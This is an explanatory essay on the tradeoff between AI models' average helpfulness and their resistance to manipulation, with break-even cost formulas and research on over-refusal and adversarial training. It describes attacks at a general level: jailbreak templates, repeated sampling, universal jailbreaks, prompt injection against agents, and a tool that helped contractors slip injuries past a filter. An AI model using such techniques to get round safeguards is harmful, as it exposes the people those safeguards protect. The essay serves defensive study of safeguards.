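# Average Alignment Versus Worst-Case Manipulability in AI Deployment Decisions

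## The choice between better typical behaviour and resistance to manipulation

Developers train AI language models to help users and to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm. Some people try to get around those refusals, so developers add safeguards such as further training, automatic filters, and identity checks. But a filter that stops an attacker also blocks some harmless requests, and a more cautious model sometimes refuses questions it should have answered. At each release, a developer has to decide how much ordinary usefulness to give up for greater resistance to manipulation.

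Suppose a developer can release only one of two versions of a model. Version A answers 99.9% of harmless requests well, but a patient attacker needs an hour to find a technique that extracts what the developer meant to withhold. Version B answers 99% of harmless requests well and resists the same attacker for weeks. On a million harmless requests a day, A fails about 1,000 times and B about 10,000.

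*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an aligned model as one that responds helpfully and avoids causing harm. By that standard, neither version is simply "more aligned", because A falls short on avoiding harm and B on being helpful. Which shortfall matters more depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools would give. If the model helps schoolchildren with essays, and an attacker could get nothing from it that a search engine would not supply, accepting B's extra 9,000 failures a day prevents almost no harm. If it can find and exploit flaws in other people's software, an hour of resistance is very little protection. A break-even calculation can put both shortfalls on one scale, given estimates of how many attackers there are and how much damage each could do.

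### A mean and a maximum

Average alignment is how well a model behaves across the inputs it typically receives. It is the mean score of the model's answers, weighted by how often each kind of request arrives. A change in the mix of requests can therefore change the average even if the model stays the same. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely prompts were to trigger severe overuse of computing resources in twelve models, and the estimates varied substantially with both the assumed mix of prompts and the model.

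Worst-case manipulability is how badly someone who chooses the inputs can make a model behave. It is a maximum, and it needs a budget attached, because an attacker with unlimited tries will get something out of almost any model. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write it as a function of the number of queries *q*:

GAS(*q*) = the largest value of *H*(*x*) among the prompts *x* that the attacker has found within *q* queries

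*H*(*x*) is the probability that the model's response to prompt *x* becomes harmful, estimated from the most likely continuations, and GAS stands for generative-attack susceptibility. The function can only rise as *q* grows. It would climb steeply within an hour's worth of queries for version A but stay low for weeks for B. Adversarial robustness, the opposite of manipulability, is resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail.

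A model can have a good average and still fail badly under attack, because attacks are such a small part of traffic. If one request in a million comes from an attacker and the model fails every one of them, its average falls by 0.0001 percentage points, far too little to detect with a test of a few thousand ordinary prompts. Rare failures also occur without an attacker when a model handles enough requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output will produce one a day on average if it receives a million requests a day.

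The same team gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single try. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeated sampling also changed the ranking of models. A Llama model that had looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B looked less safe after 1,000 samples. Repeating a request is about the simplest attack there is, so these figures are a lower bound on how easily the models can be manipulated.

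Kapoor and colleagues found a similar reversal with cleverer attacks. Four open models all scored zero on the usual test, refusing each of 100 harmful requests when asked once. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B put 0.4% of its probability on harmful continuations, and Mistral-7B put 21.1%. The researchers then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates (a jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent). The worst template raised Qwen to 90.7% and Mistral to 78.2%, so Qwen, which had looked much safer than Mistral, became the more vulnerable of the two.

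Developers can, to some extent, extrapolate from test results to rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, fitted a line through the ten riskiest on a suitable scale, and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. Using at most 1,000 test queries, they forecast how likely the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries was to produce a bad answer, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it covers growth in traffic but not an attacker who learns from each refusal.

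For such attackers, expert time is a more natural budget than the number of queries. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. Finding one took 10 minutes on one system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, which required a new technique. Version A's hour falls within that range, while Version B's weeks are well beyond it. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, as capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

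Gains in resistance need not always reduce ordinary usefulness. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did much better on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%. A developer with a model like Airavata-7B can therefore improve both at once. But the study compared different developers' products, and its harmful prompts came from fixed test sets that were not adapted to each model. A developer with one good model, who has already made the improvements that involve no tradeoff, faces a harder choice. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) did find a tradeoff across products among models that use tools. Models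 that completed more of their tasks while under attack tended to stop fewer of the attacks, with a correlation of −0.57.

### Counting both kinds of failure

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed in a given test. Failures on harmless requests go by two names, depending on where they happen. Over-refusal is the model's own refusal of a harmless request. A false positive is a harmless request that a safety classifier blocks, the classifier being a separate, usually smaller system that checks inputs or outputs. The user may not be able to tell them apart, but the developer corrects over-refusal by retraining the model and false positives by adjusting the filter. Invented results for the two versions might look like this:

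| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests in the test | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model refuses (over-refusal) | 4 (0.04%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Classifier blocks (false positive) | 6 (0.06%) | 70 (0.7%) |
| User gets a good answer | 9,990 (99.9%) | 9,900 (99%) |
| Attack attempts in the test | 200 | 200 |
| Attack succeeds (attack success rate) | 120 (60%) | 4 (2%) |

Extra failures on harmless requests seldom fall evenly on all users, so the gap of 0.9 percentage points may not be trivial. If security engineers sent 3% of these requests and all of B's extra failures fell on them, B would fail on an additional 30% of their requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found refusals in 12.2%. Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for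 prompts of equivalent meaning without them.

Attack success rates need as much care. The four successful attacks on B could be stray answers or the first sign of a universal jailbreak, and the percentage is the same either way. The percentage also hides the effort an attack takes, as *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues. If testers allow ten tries, a model that fails on the first and a model that fails on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate. The paper proposes counting the computation an attacker uses. Ten tries with ready-made templates broke the smallest Qwen2.5 model on 99% of requests and a model fourteen times its size on 94%, but reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model. Part of that difference reflects the extra computation a larger model needs for each try rather than greater resistance.

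Measured resistance to manipulation also depends on how the answers are graded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the AI grader sometimes refused to grade a harmful answer. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

### Where a developer can add resistance

Training is the innermost layer of defence. A developer can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and can use adversarial training, which includes attacks among the training examples so that the model learns to resist them. Because the model uses the same parameters for all requests, this can also make it more cautious with ordinary questions.

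Classifiers are filters placed around the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these filters, sorts them by whether they act before the model receives a prompt, while it generates an answer, or afterwards. The developer chooses how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, and can add a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones that look similar. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes doing this on a large scale for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. Requests blocked there go to a less capable model, which is known as fallback and makes a false positive less disruptive to the user than an outright refusal.

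How much a defence worsens typical behaviour also depends on the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same defence could behave very differently from one model to another, so developers cannot rely on results from other models to predict its effect on their own. In one test, a defence in which the model scrutinises requests for harm led Gemma, Google's open model, to refuse outright more than half of a set of safe prompts that merely sound risky.

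Limits on tools do not depend on the model's judgement. If an agent can read a mailbox but cannot send mail, no message, however cunning, can trick it into forwarding the contents by mail. The user then has to send any mail themselves, which is a predictable loss of convenience.

A developer can keep a model highly capable but limit who has access to that capability. Under verified access, vetted users receive a version with fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes such arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI for models with strong cyber capabilities.

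Monitoring happens after the model answers, so it cannot take back a harmful answer, but it lets the developer ban accounts and fix the weakness an attacker used. It also makes repeated attempts harder to hide. A customer who tries 10,000 times through an account is conspicuous, whereas a researcher with a copy of the model can easily make that many attempts.

Developers increasingly combine these layers, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. How much the combination adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they miss the same attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacks on an undefended model succeeded 74% of the time. A separate guard model reduced that to 3%, but five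 of the other six safeguards left it statistically indistinguishable from no defence. A developer who combines all seven might wrongly block requests at every layer and get no more protection than the guard model provides alone.

### Four settings and their attackers

The available layers of defence, and the people they have to stop, depend on how people get access to the model. Security engineers start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they will spend.

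In a public chat service, the attacker is a user. Anyone can open an account and keep rewording a request, but they can reach the model only through what they type or upload. The developer runs the model, so it can filter and log traffic, ban users and repair the model. The burden of caution falls on a very large and varied public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback. That figure is also an average, and it does not show whose sessions made up the rest.

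When a model works as an agent, the attacker can be a third party and the victim the customer. An agent reads web pages, documents and messages while it works for an honest user, and a third party can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that a hostile message turns against its owner. Refusing to continue defeats the attack but may leave the task undone, so defence depends more on limiting the agent's tools than it does in chat.

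For vetted customers, the developer relaxes the filters and relies on knowing who is using the model. The attacker is then an insider or someone using a stolen account. In April 2026, an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. A developer that makes a model less resistant to manipulation for vetted customers has to compensate with stronger account security and monitoring.

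Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its parameters, which gives anyone, including an attacker, full control to run and alter it. According to AISI's trends report, basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, users can switch off the surrounding classifiers, and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer hosts. The remaining defence is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found that such filtering worked in open models of proteins but would not necessarily survive further training by a user.

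Open models also limit how long a closed model's resistance to manipulation can matter. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap persists, safeguards on a new closed model can keep its cyber capabilities from becoming widely available for some months. Much of the safeguards' value depends on whether defenders use that time to find and fix the flaws attackers would look for.

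## How to calculate whether resistance is worth its cost

The more resistant version of a model is the better one to release when the harm it prevents outweighs the ordinary usefulness it gives up. A developer can estimate both from a few quantities, and should prefer the resistant version when

*N* × *f* × *c* < *A* × *s* × *u* × *H*

The left side is the cost of the extra wrongful blocks, counting both over-refusals and false positives, and the right side is the harm prevented.

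| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Conversations in the period | 100 million |
| *f* | Added rate of wrongful blocks | 0.1 percentage points |
| *c* | Cost of each wrongful block | $1 |
| *A* | Serious attackers in the period | 100 |
| *s* | Fall in an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards | 50 percentage points |
| *u* | Uplift, as the rise in the chance of a completed attack once the model helps | 10 percentage points |
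| *H* | Harm from one completed attack | unknown |

With these values, the resistant version blocks 100,000 more harmless conversations, at a cost of $100,000. It also denies the model's help to 50 more attackers. One in ten of them would have completed an attack only because of that help, so the resistant version prevents 5 attacks. It breaks even if each attack does $20,000 of harm. If it adds 5 percentage points of wrongful blocks instead of 0.1, the cost is $5 million and the break-even harm is $1 million per attack. The developer only needs to judge whether *H* is above or below the break-even figure.

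*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates misuse risk with almost the same product: the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would have done without AI, which serves the same purpose as *u*. To show the scale of cybercrime, it cites FBI figures of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. That is about $19,300 per complaint, close to the first break-even figure and far below the second. To break even, a filter that wrongly blocks an extra 5% of conversations would need to stop attacks much more damaging than the average reported internet crime.

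### What a wrongful block costs

The $1 in the example is a guess, and the available evidence supports figures from cents to tens of dollars. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for the work in each of 100,000 conversations, then multiplied the time by typical wages. The work in the median conversation was worth about $54. If each block costs $54, the two break-even figures rise to about $1.1 million and $54 million.

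But few blocked users lose the whole value of the work, since they can reword the request, use another tool or do the task themselves. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured something closer to the actual loss, using choice experiments to estimate how much US adults would need to be paid to give up all AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the mean was $124.50 and the median $11.40. Assuming 30 conversations a month, that is about $4 per conversation at the mean and 38 cents at the median. A dollar is therefore reasonable for a typical user, but too low for the minority who get outsized value from these tools. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* infers that there is such a minority from the gap between the mean and the median.

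Fallback lowers *c*, the average cost of a block. If a less capable model answers nine out of ten blocked requests well, *c* drops from $1 to 10 cents, and the break-even figures drop to $2,000 and $100,000. The developer could then block ten times as many harmless requests for the same total cost. A fallback rate like Fable 5's is therefore much easier to justify than the same rate of outright refusals. The saving is smallest on difficult work, where the user needed the stronger model. It also depends on the weaker model giving attackers little uplift.

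### Attackers who keep trying

The fall in an attacker's chance of success, *s*, is easy to misjudge, because tests usually report success per try and attackers rarely stop at one. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that gives way once in 1,000 tries sounds secure, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of success. Suppose a new safeguard makes each try ten times less likely to work:

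| | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| *p* = 0.01% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Fall in chance of success (*s*) | 54 points | 37 points | almost 0 |

The filter is worth a lot against someone who gives up after 1,000 tries but practically nothing against someone who can make 100,000. A developer who bans accounts after repeated suspicious requests keeps the number of tries, *n*, low, so the filter is more useful when combined with monitoring.

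Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who learns from refusals will succeed sooner than the formula predicts, and if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, later attackers may succeed on the first try. The chance of success also varies between prompts. Jones and colleagues account for this by multiplying each query's chance of failure, so the risk over *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). They found that this risk could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

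Ordinary tests are too small to measure a very low *p*. Even OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts, loses resolution when events are rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the riskiest test queries, gets round this. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability *p* that each query would draw out specific harmful information. They converted *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the share *S* that exceeds a given score follows roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

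log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Because *a* is negative, the worst score rises by the same amount each time *n* grows tenfold. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, they underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a release look safer than it is.

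The method does worse on messier data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, by a factor of about 60 in one case chosen to illustrate a large error. They explain that a line fitted to common kinds of prompt can't account for a rare kind that is missing from the test. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. Attackers look for those prompts, so the forecast is a poor guide to *s*.

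To make forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models so that their worst failures would follow the line more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. If the approach works on commercial models, developers could estimate rare failures more reliably before release.

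### From red-team hours to harm prevented

For attackers who adapt, a developer can measure effort directly by hiring a red team, people who try to break the safeguards so that the developer can learn how hard it is. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to turn the red team's hours into an estimate of harm. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

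*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula, *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The developer estimates *p*(*t*) first for a world without the model and then for an unrestricted model. Safeguards delay the second curve. If the red team's results suggest that bypassing them adds *E* days, a novice who would reach a given chance of success after *t* days with the unrestricted model reaches it after *t* + *E* days.

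Suppose a novice needs 300 days to reach a 2% chance of success without AI and 100 days with an unrestricted model. Safeguards that add 50 days leave most of the model's uplift in place, but adding 200 days removes the time saving altogether, and many novices will have given up by then. A developer can get the whole right side of the break-even rule by calculating *R* for both versions of a model and subtracting one from the other, without estimating *s* and *u* separately.

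The developer counts a ban as time the attacker loses. Red team members keep their accounts during the main test but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get new accounts. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do after getting the model's help. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would have enough time. A month would be much too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

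They call their approach "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also deliberately err towards overestimating risk, which makes sense when the aim is to show that risk is below a fixed limit. But in a break-even calculation, being cautious about only one side biases the result. A developer who overstates the harm from attacks but uses a central estimate for the cost of wrongful blocks will block too much. Clymer and colleagues warn of a similar problem when they say that overly conservative evaluations may end up "crying wolf".

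### When almost everyone is harmless

Attackers are rare enough that even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless people. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and a filter flags every attacker but only 0.1% of harmless users. It then flags about 1,000 harmless people for each attacker. If the 0.1% applies to each request instead, a harmless user's chance of being flagged grows with the number of requests, by the same formula as for repeated tries. If every harmless user sends 100 requests, each has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful flag, and the filter flags about 95,000 harmless people for each attacker.

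The right response to these odds depends on what happens to the people flagged. A developer who banned or reported all of them would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000 at best. But blocking one request from each of 1,000 harmless users costs only about $1,000 at $1 a block, which may be worth paying to stop one serious attacker.

Defences that block indiscriminately fare much worse. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching an irrelevant image to a question made several models more likely to refuse it. In the most affected model, refusals of harmless borderline questions rose by 51 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by 18. If one request in ten is harmful, that trade is worth making only if a harmful answer is more than about 25 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If one in a hundred is harmful, the threshold rises to about 280 times, and at one in a thousand it is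 about 2,800 times.

Anthropic asks its models to reason about the whole population of users in a similar way. Claude usually cannot check who is writing, so *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. Claude's decisions are then "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, Claude can answer, because most senders are probably curious or careful and the few who mean harm gain little from information they could easily find elsewhere. But Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most people requesting them have bad intentions, because the potential harm is small or the benefit to the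 other users is large.

Under the one-in-a-million standard, a model refuses a million people to stop one attacker. If each refusal costs $1, this breaks even when the expected harm from helping the attacker is $1 million. If each refusal costs $54, the break-even harm is $54 million. The expected harm from helping with a weapon that could kill thousands of people is well above both figures, while the expected harm from helping with an ordinary scam is below them.

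Anthropic gives no such figures and leaves the weighing to Claude's judgement, but its list of considerations covers much of the right side of the rule: the probability of harm, the difference Claude's help would make, the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. The instruction never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe covers the left side. The constitution sometimes departs from purely weighing harms against benefits. For example, it says Claude should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them freely would be out of character. The break-even rule would give no reason to hesitate in that case, because *u* would be near zero.

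### Objections to the rule

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the expected harm from an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The scenario assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. The 90% range for total expected deaths in the scenario is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical limit.

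A harm estimate that is too uncertain to set a safety standard can still be good enough for a break-even decision. Suppose a broad biology filter wrongly blocks 10 million conversations a year at $54 each, a cost of $540 million. If Righetti's central estimate of the harm is right, the filter pays for itself by removing 0.54% of the added risk. If the true harm is only a tenth as large, the filter has to remove 5.4%.

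The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* suggests that much larger reductions are possible. The median expert it surveyed put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders together removed most of that added risk, bringing the estimate down to 0.4%, but the survey does not show how much of the fall came from the AI safeguards alone. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths. Someone who thinks irreversible catastrophes deserve extra weight would accept still more wrongful blocks.

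An attacker whom one model refuses can also try another. The rule already accounts for this, because *u* is close to zero when a freely available model does the same job, and extra filtering then adds almost no benefit. For cyber tasks, the benefit lasts roughly until open models catch up with closed ones. But some attackers will not bother to switch, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues using a mathematical model of open-weight release. Even safeguards that skilled users can remove are worthwhile if they deter enough opportunistic misuse to outweigh the friction for defenders and any other benefits lost.

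The harder problem is that developers' decisions depend on one another. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. Filtering costs each $5 million in lost usefulness and prevents $20 million of harm in total, but only if both do it. If one does not filter, the other gains nothing by filtering, so each can use the other's inaction as an excuse. If both filter, they prevent $20 million of harm for $10 million. Anterola and colleagues find this dependence in the companies' own policies: Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, Google DeepMind expects its framework to reduce risk effectively for society only if other developers offer similar protection, and OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses risk. A developer that values its filter only by what competitors do today ignores its own influence on what they do next. Common minimum standards, which Anterola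 and colleagues favour, would make it easier for developers to act together.

The most practical objection is that the left side of the rule multiplies an average rate by an average cost, but wrongful blocks cluster in particular kinds of work, whose value varies widely. Anthropic estimated the average task at $133 for management, $82 for computing and mathematics, and $8 for food preparation. If half of the 100,000 extra blocks in the first example fell on security engineers at $82 each, the total cost would rise from $100,000 to $4.15 million, and the break-even harm from $20,000 to $830,000 per attack. A developer should therefore calculate the cost for each group of users and add up the results.

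Even that may be an undercount. When a filter stops an engineer from finding a flaw, the people who depend on the software stay exposed, so some of the harm on the right side of the rule also belongs on the left as a cost of the filter. Anthropic wants Claude to withhold serious help with biological weapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because Claude cannot rule out the rare attacker who tells the same story. Verified access deals with that uncertainty outside the conversation. Clymer and colleagues suggest it for university virologists, who could lose access if they broke the rules. If identity checks let all the security engineers in the example past the filter, the break-even harm would fall from $830,000 to $10,000 per attack, before counting the cost of the checks and the risk of stolen accounts.

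## What it costs to train resistance into a model

The break-even rule requires a figure for *f*, the added rate of wrongful blocks. A developer who relies on a filter can set that rate fairly directly. Training gives less control because a change aimed at attacks also affects ordinary answers, and the developer can only find out how much by testing. Training can also make answers worse without turning them into refusals, and *f* does not include that loss of quality.

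Researchers were arguing about whether such costs are avoidable before chatbots were common. They began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

### The dispute over image classifiers

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a dog for a cat by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst errors an attacker could cause:

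minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, δ is a change within the attacker's limits, and *L* measures the error. The training program alternates between finding the most damaging change to each image and adjusting the parameters so that the model does better on the changed image.

Classifiers trained this way usually do worse on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that this loss can be inherent in the data. In the paper's example, a classifier has to tell two classes apart using many weak features and one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and each averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of about 1. Any one of them is right only 51% of the time,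 but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the shift is too small to change its sign. But the average of the weak features moves from +0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that relied on that average is wrong 99.9% of the time.

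A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability *p*, and a classifier gets a share *e* of ordinary inputs wrong, then

accuracy under attack ≤ *e* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

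The limit comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features indicate different labels. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier with only 1% error overall must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those inputs. Under attack, the weak features are wrong instead, and the strong feature is right on 95% of inputs. These inputs are indistinguishable from the ordinary ones on which the strong feature was wrong, so the classifier follows the weak features again and gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all inputs. More training data would not help, because the same limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the data.

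In this example, a developer gives up 4 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs to gain at least 76 points under attack. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the exchange is certain to reduce total harm once attackers send more than 5% of the inputs. If they send one in a million, a mistake under attack might have to be up to about 53,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one for the exchange to be worthwhile.

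Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images need not force this trade-off. They measured how far apart the classes were in four standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, the closest two training images from different categories differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack in robustness tests changes each value by no more than 0.031. The smallest gap in the four datasets was between photographs of house numbers, and it was three times the largest change the usual attack makes, after the researchers removed three flawed images.

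With gaps that wide, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and resistant. Suppose every image is at least 2*r* away from any image of another class, and an attacker can only move it by less than *r*. The altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class labels it correctly. The example from Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because the noise in its features makes some members of one class look just like members of the other.

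Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of ordinary accuracy on training methods instead. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got 93.8% of new images right, but none under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 43.5% and cut ordinary accuracy to 83.5%. Yet the adversarially trained classifier got about 93% of its training images right under attack, so much of its resistance did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, narrowed the gap between training and new images. On images of house numbers, adding dropout to one robust training method raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

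Ordinary training with dropout still reached 96.7% accuracy on unaltered house numbers, so training for resistance still lost some accuracy. A proof that a good classifier exists does not show how to train it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tidy benchmarks and tiny pixel changes cover only a small part of what attackers can do. Their results do show that a measured loss of accuracy may come more from the training method than from the task.

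### A task where resistance was cheap

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on text. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for continuing stories without injuring any of the characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if that probability was too high.

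Redwood trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more than 12,000 further examples. In the third, Redwood gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

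After the filter was trained on attacks, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The filter still performed about as well on ordinary stories.

The researchers also made the filter extremely cautious by setting it to reject any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.18%. In a test of 100,033 ordinary passages, it missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Even so, human raters preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality.

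A false positive rate of 25% would ruin a chat service, but in this task the model could easily replace a wrongly rejected sentence. The filter rejected 50–60% of the model's proposals, so the system needed 2 to 2.5 attempts on average to find a usable one. A story can continue in many ways without an injury, and the reader never sees the rejected sentences. In the break-even rule, *f* was large, but *c*, the harm from each wrongful block, was close to zero.

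When someone asks a chat model how to treat a burn, every good answer mentions an injury, so a filter that blocks any mention of injury would reject the second and third attempts along with the first. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their cautious threshold might not work so well for open-ended writing.

The gain in resistance was modest too. Before any training on attacks, the original classifier also missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious passages at a similarly strict threshold, so the low failure rate on ordinary stories came from the threshold. Adversarial training made attacks with the tool take 13 minutes longer, and it did not eliminate serious failures. Most of the contractors' late successes were borderline cases, but the researchers could still use the tool to get passages with direct injuries past the classifier.

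### Training a chat model on attacks

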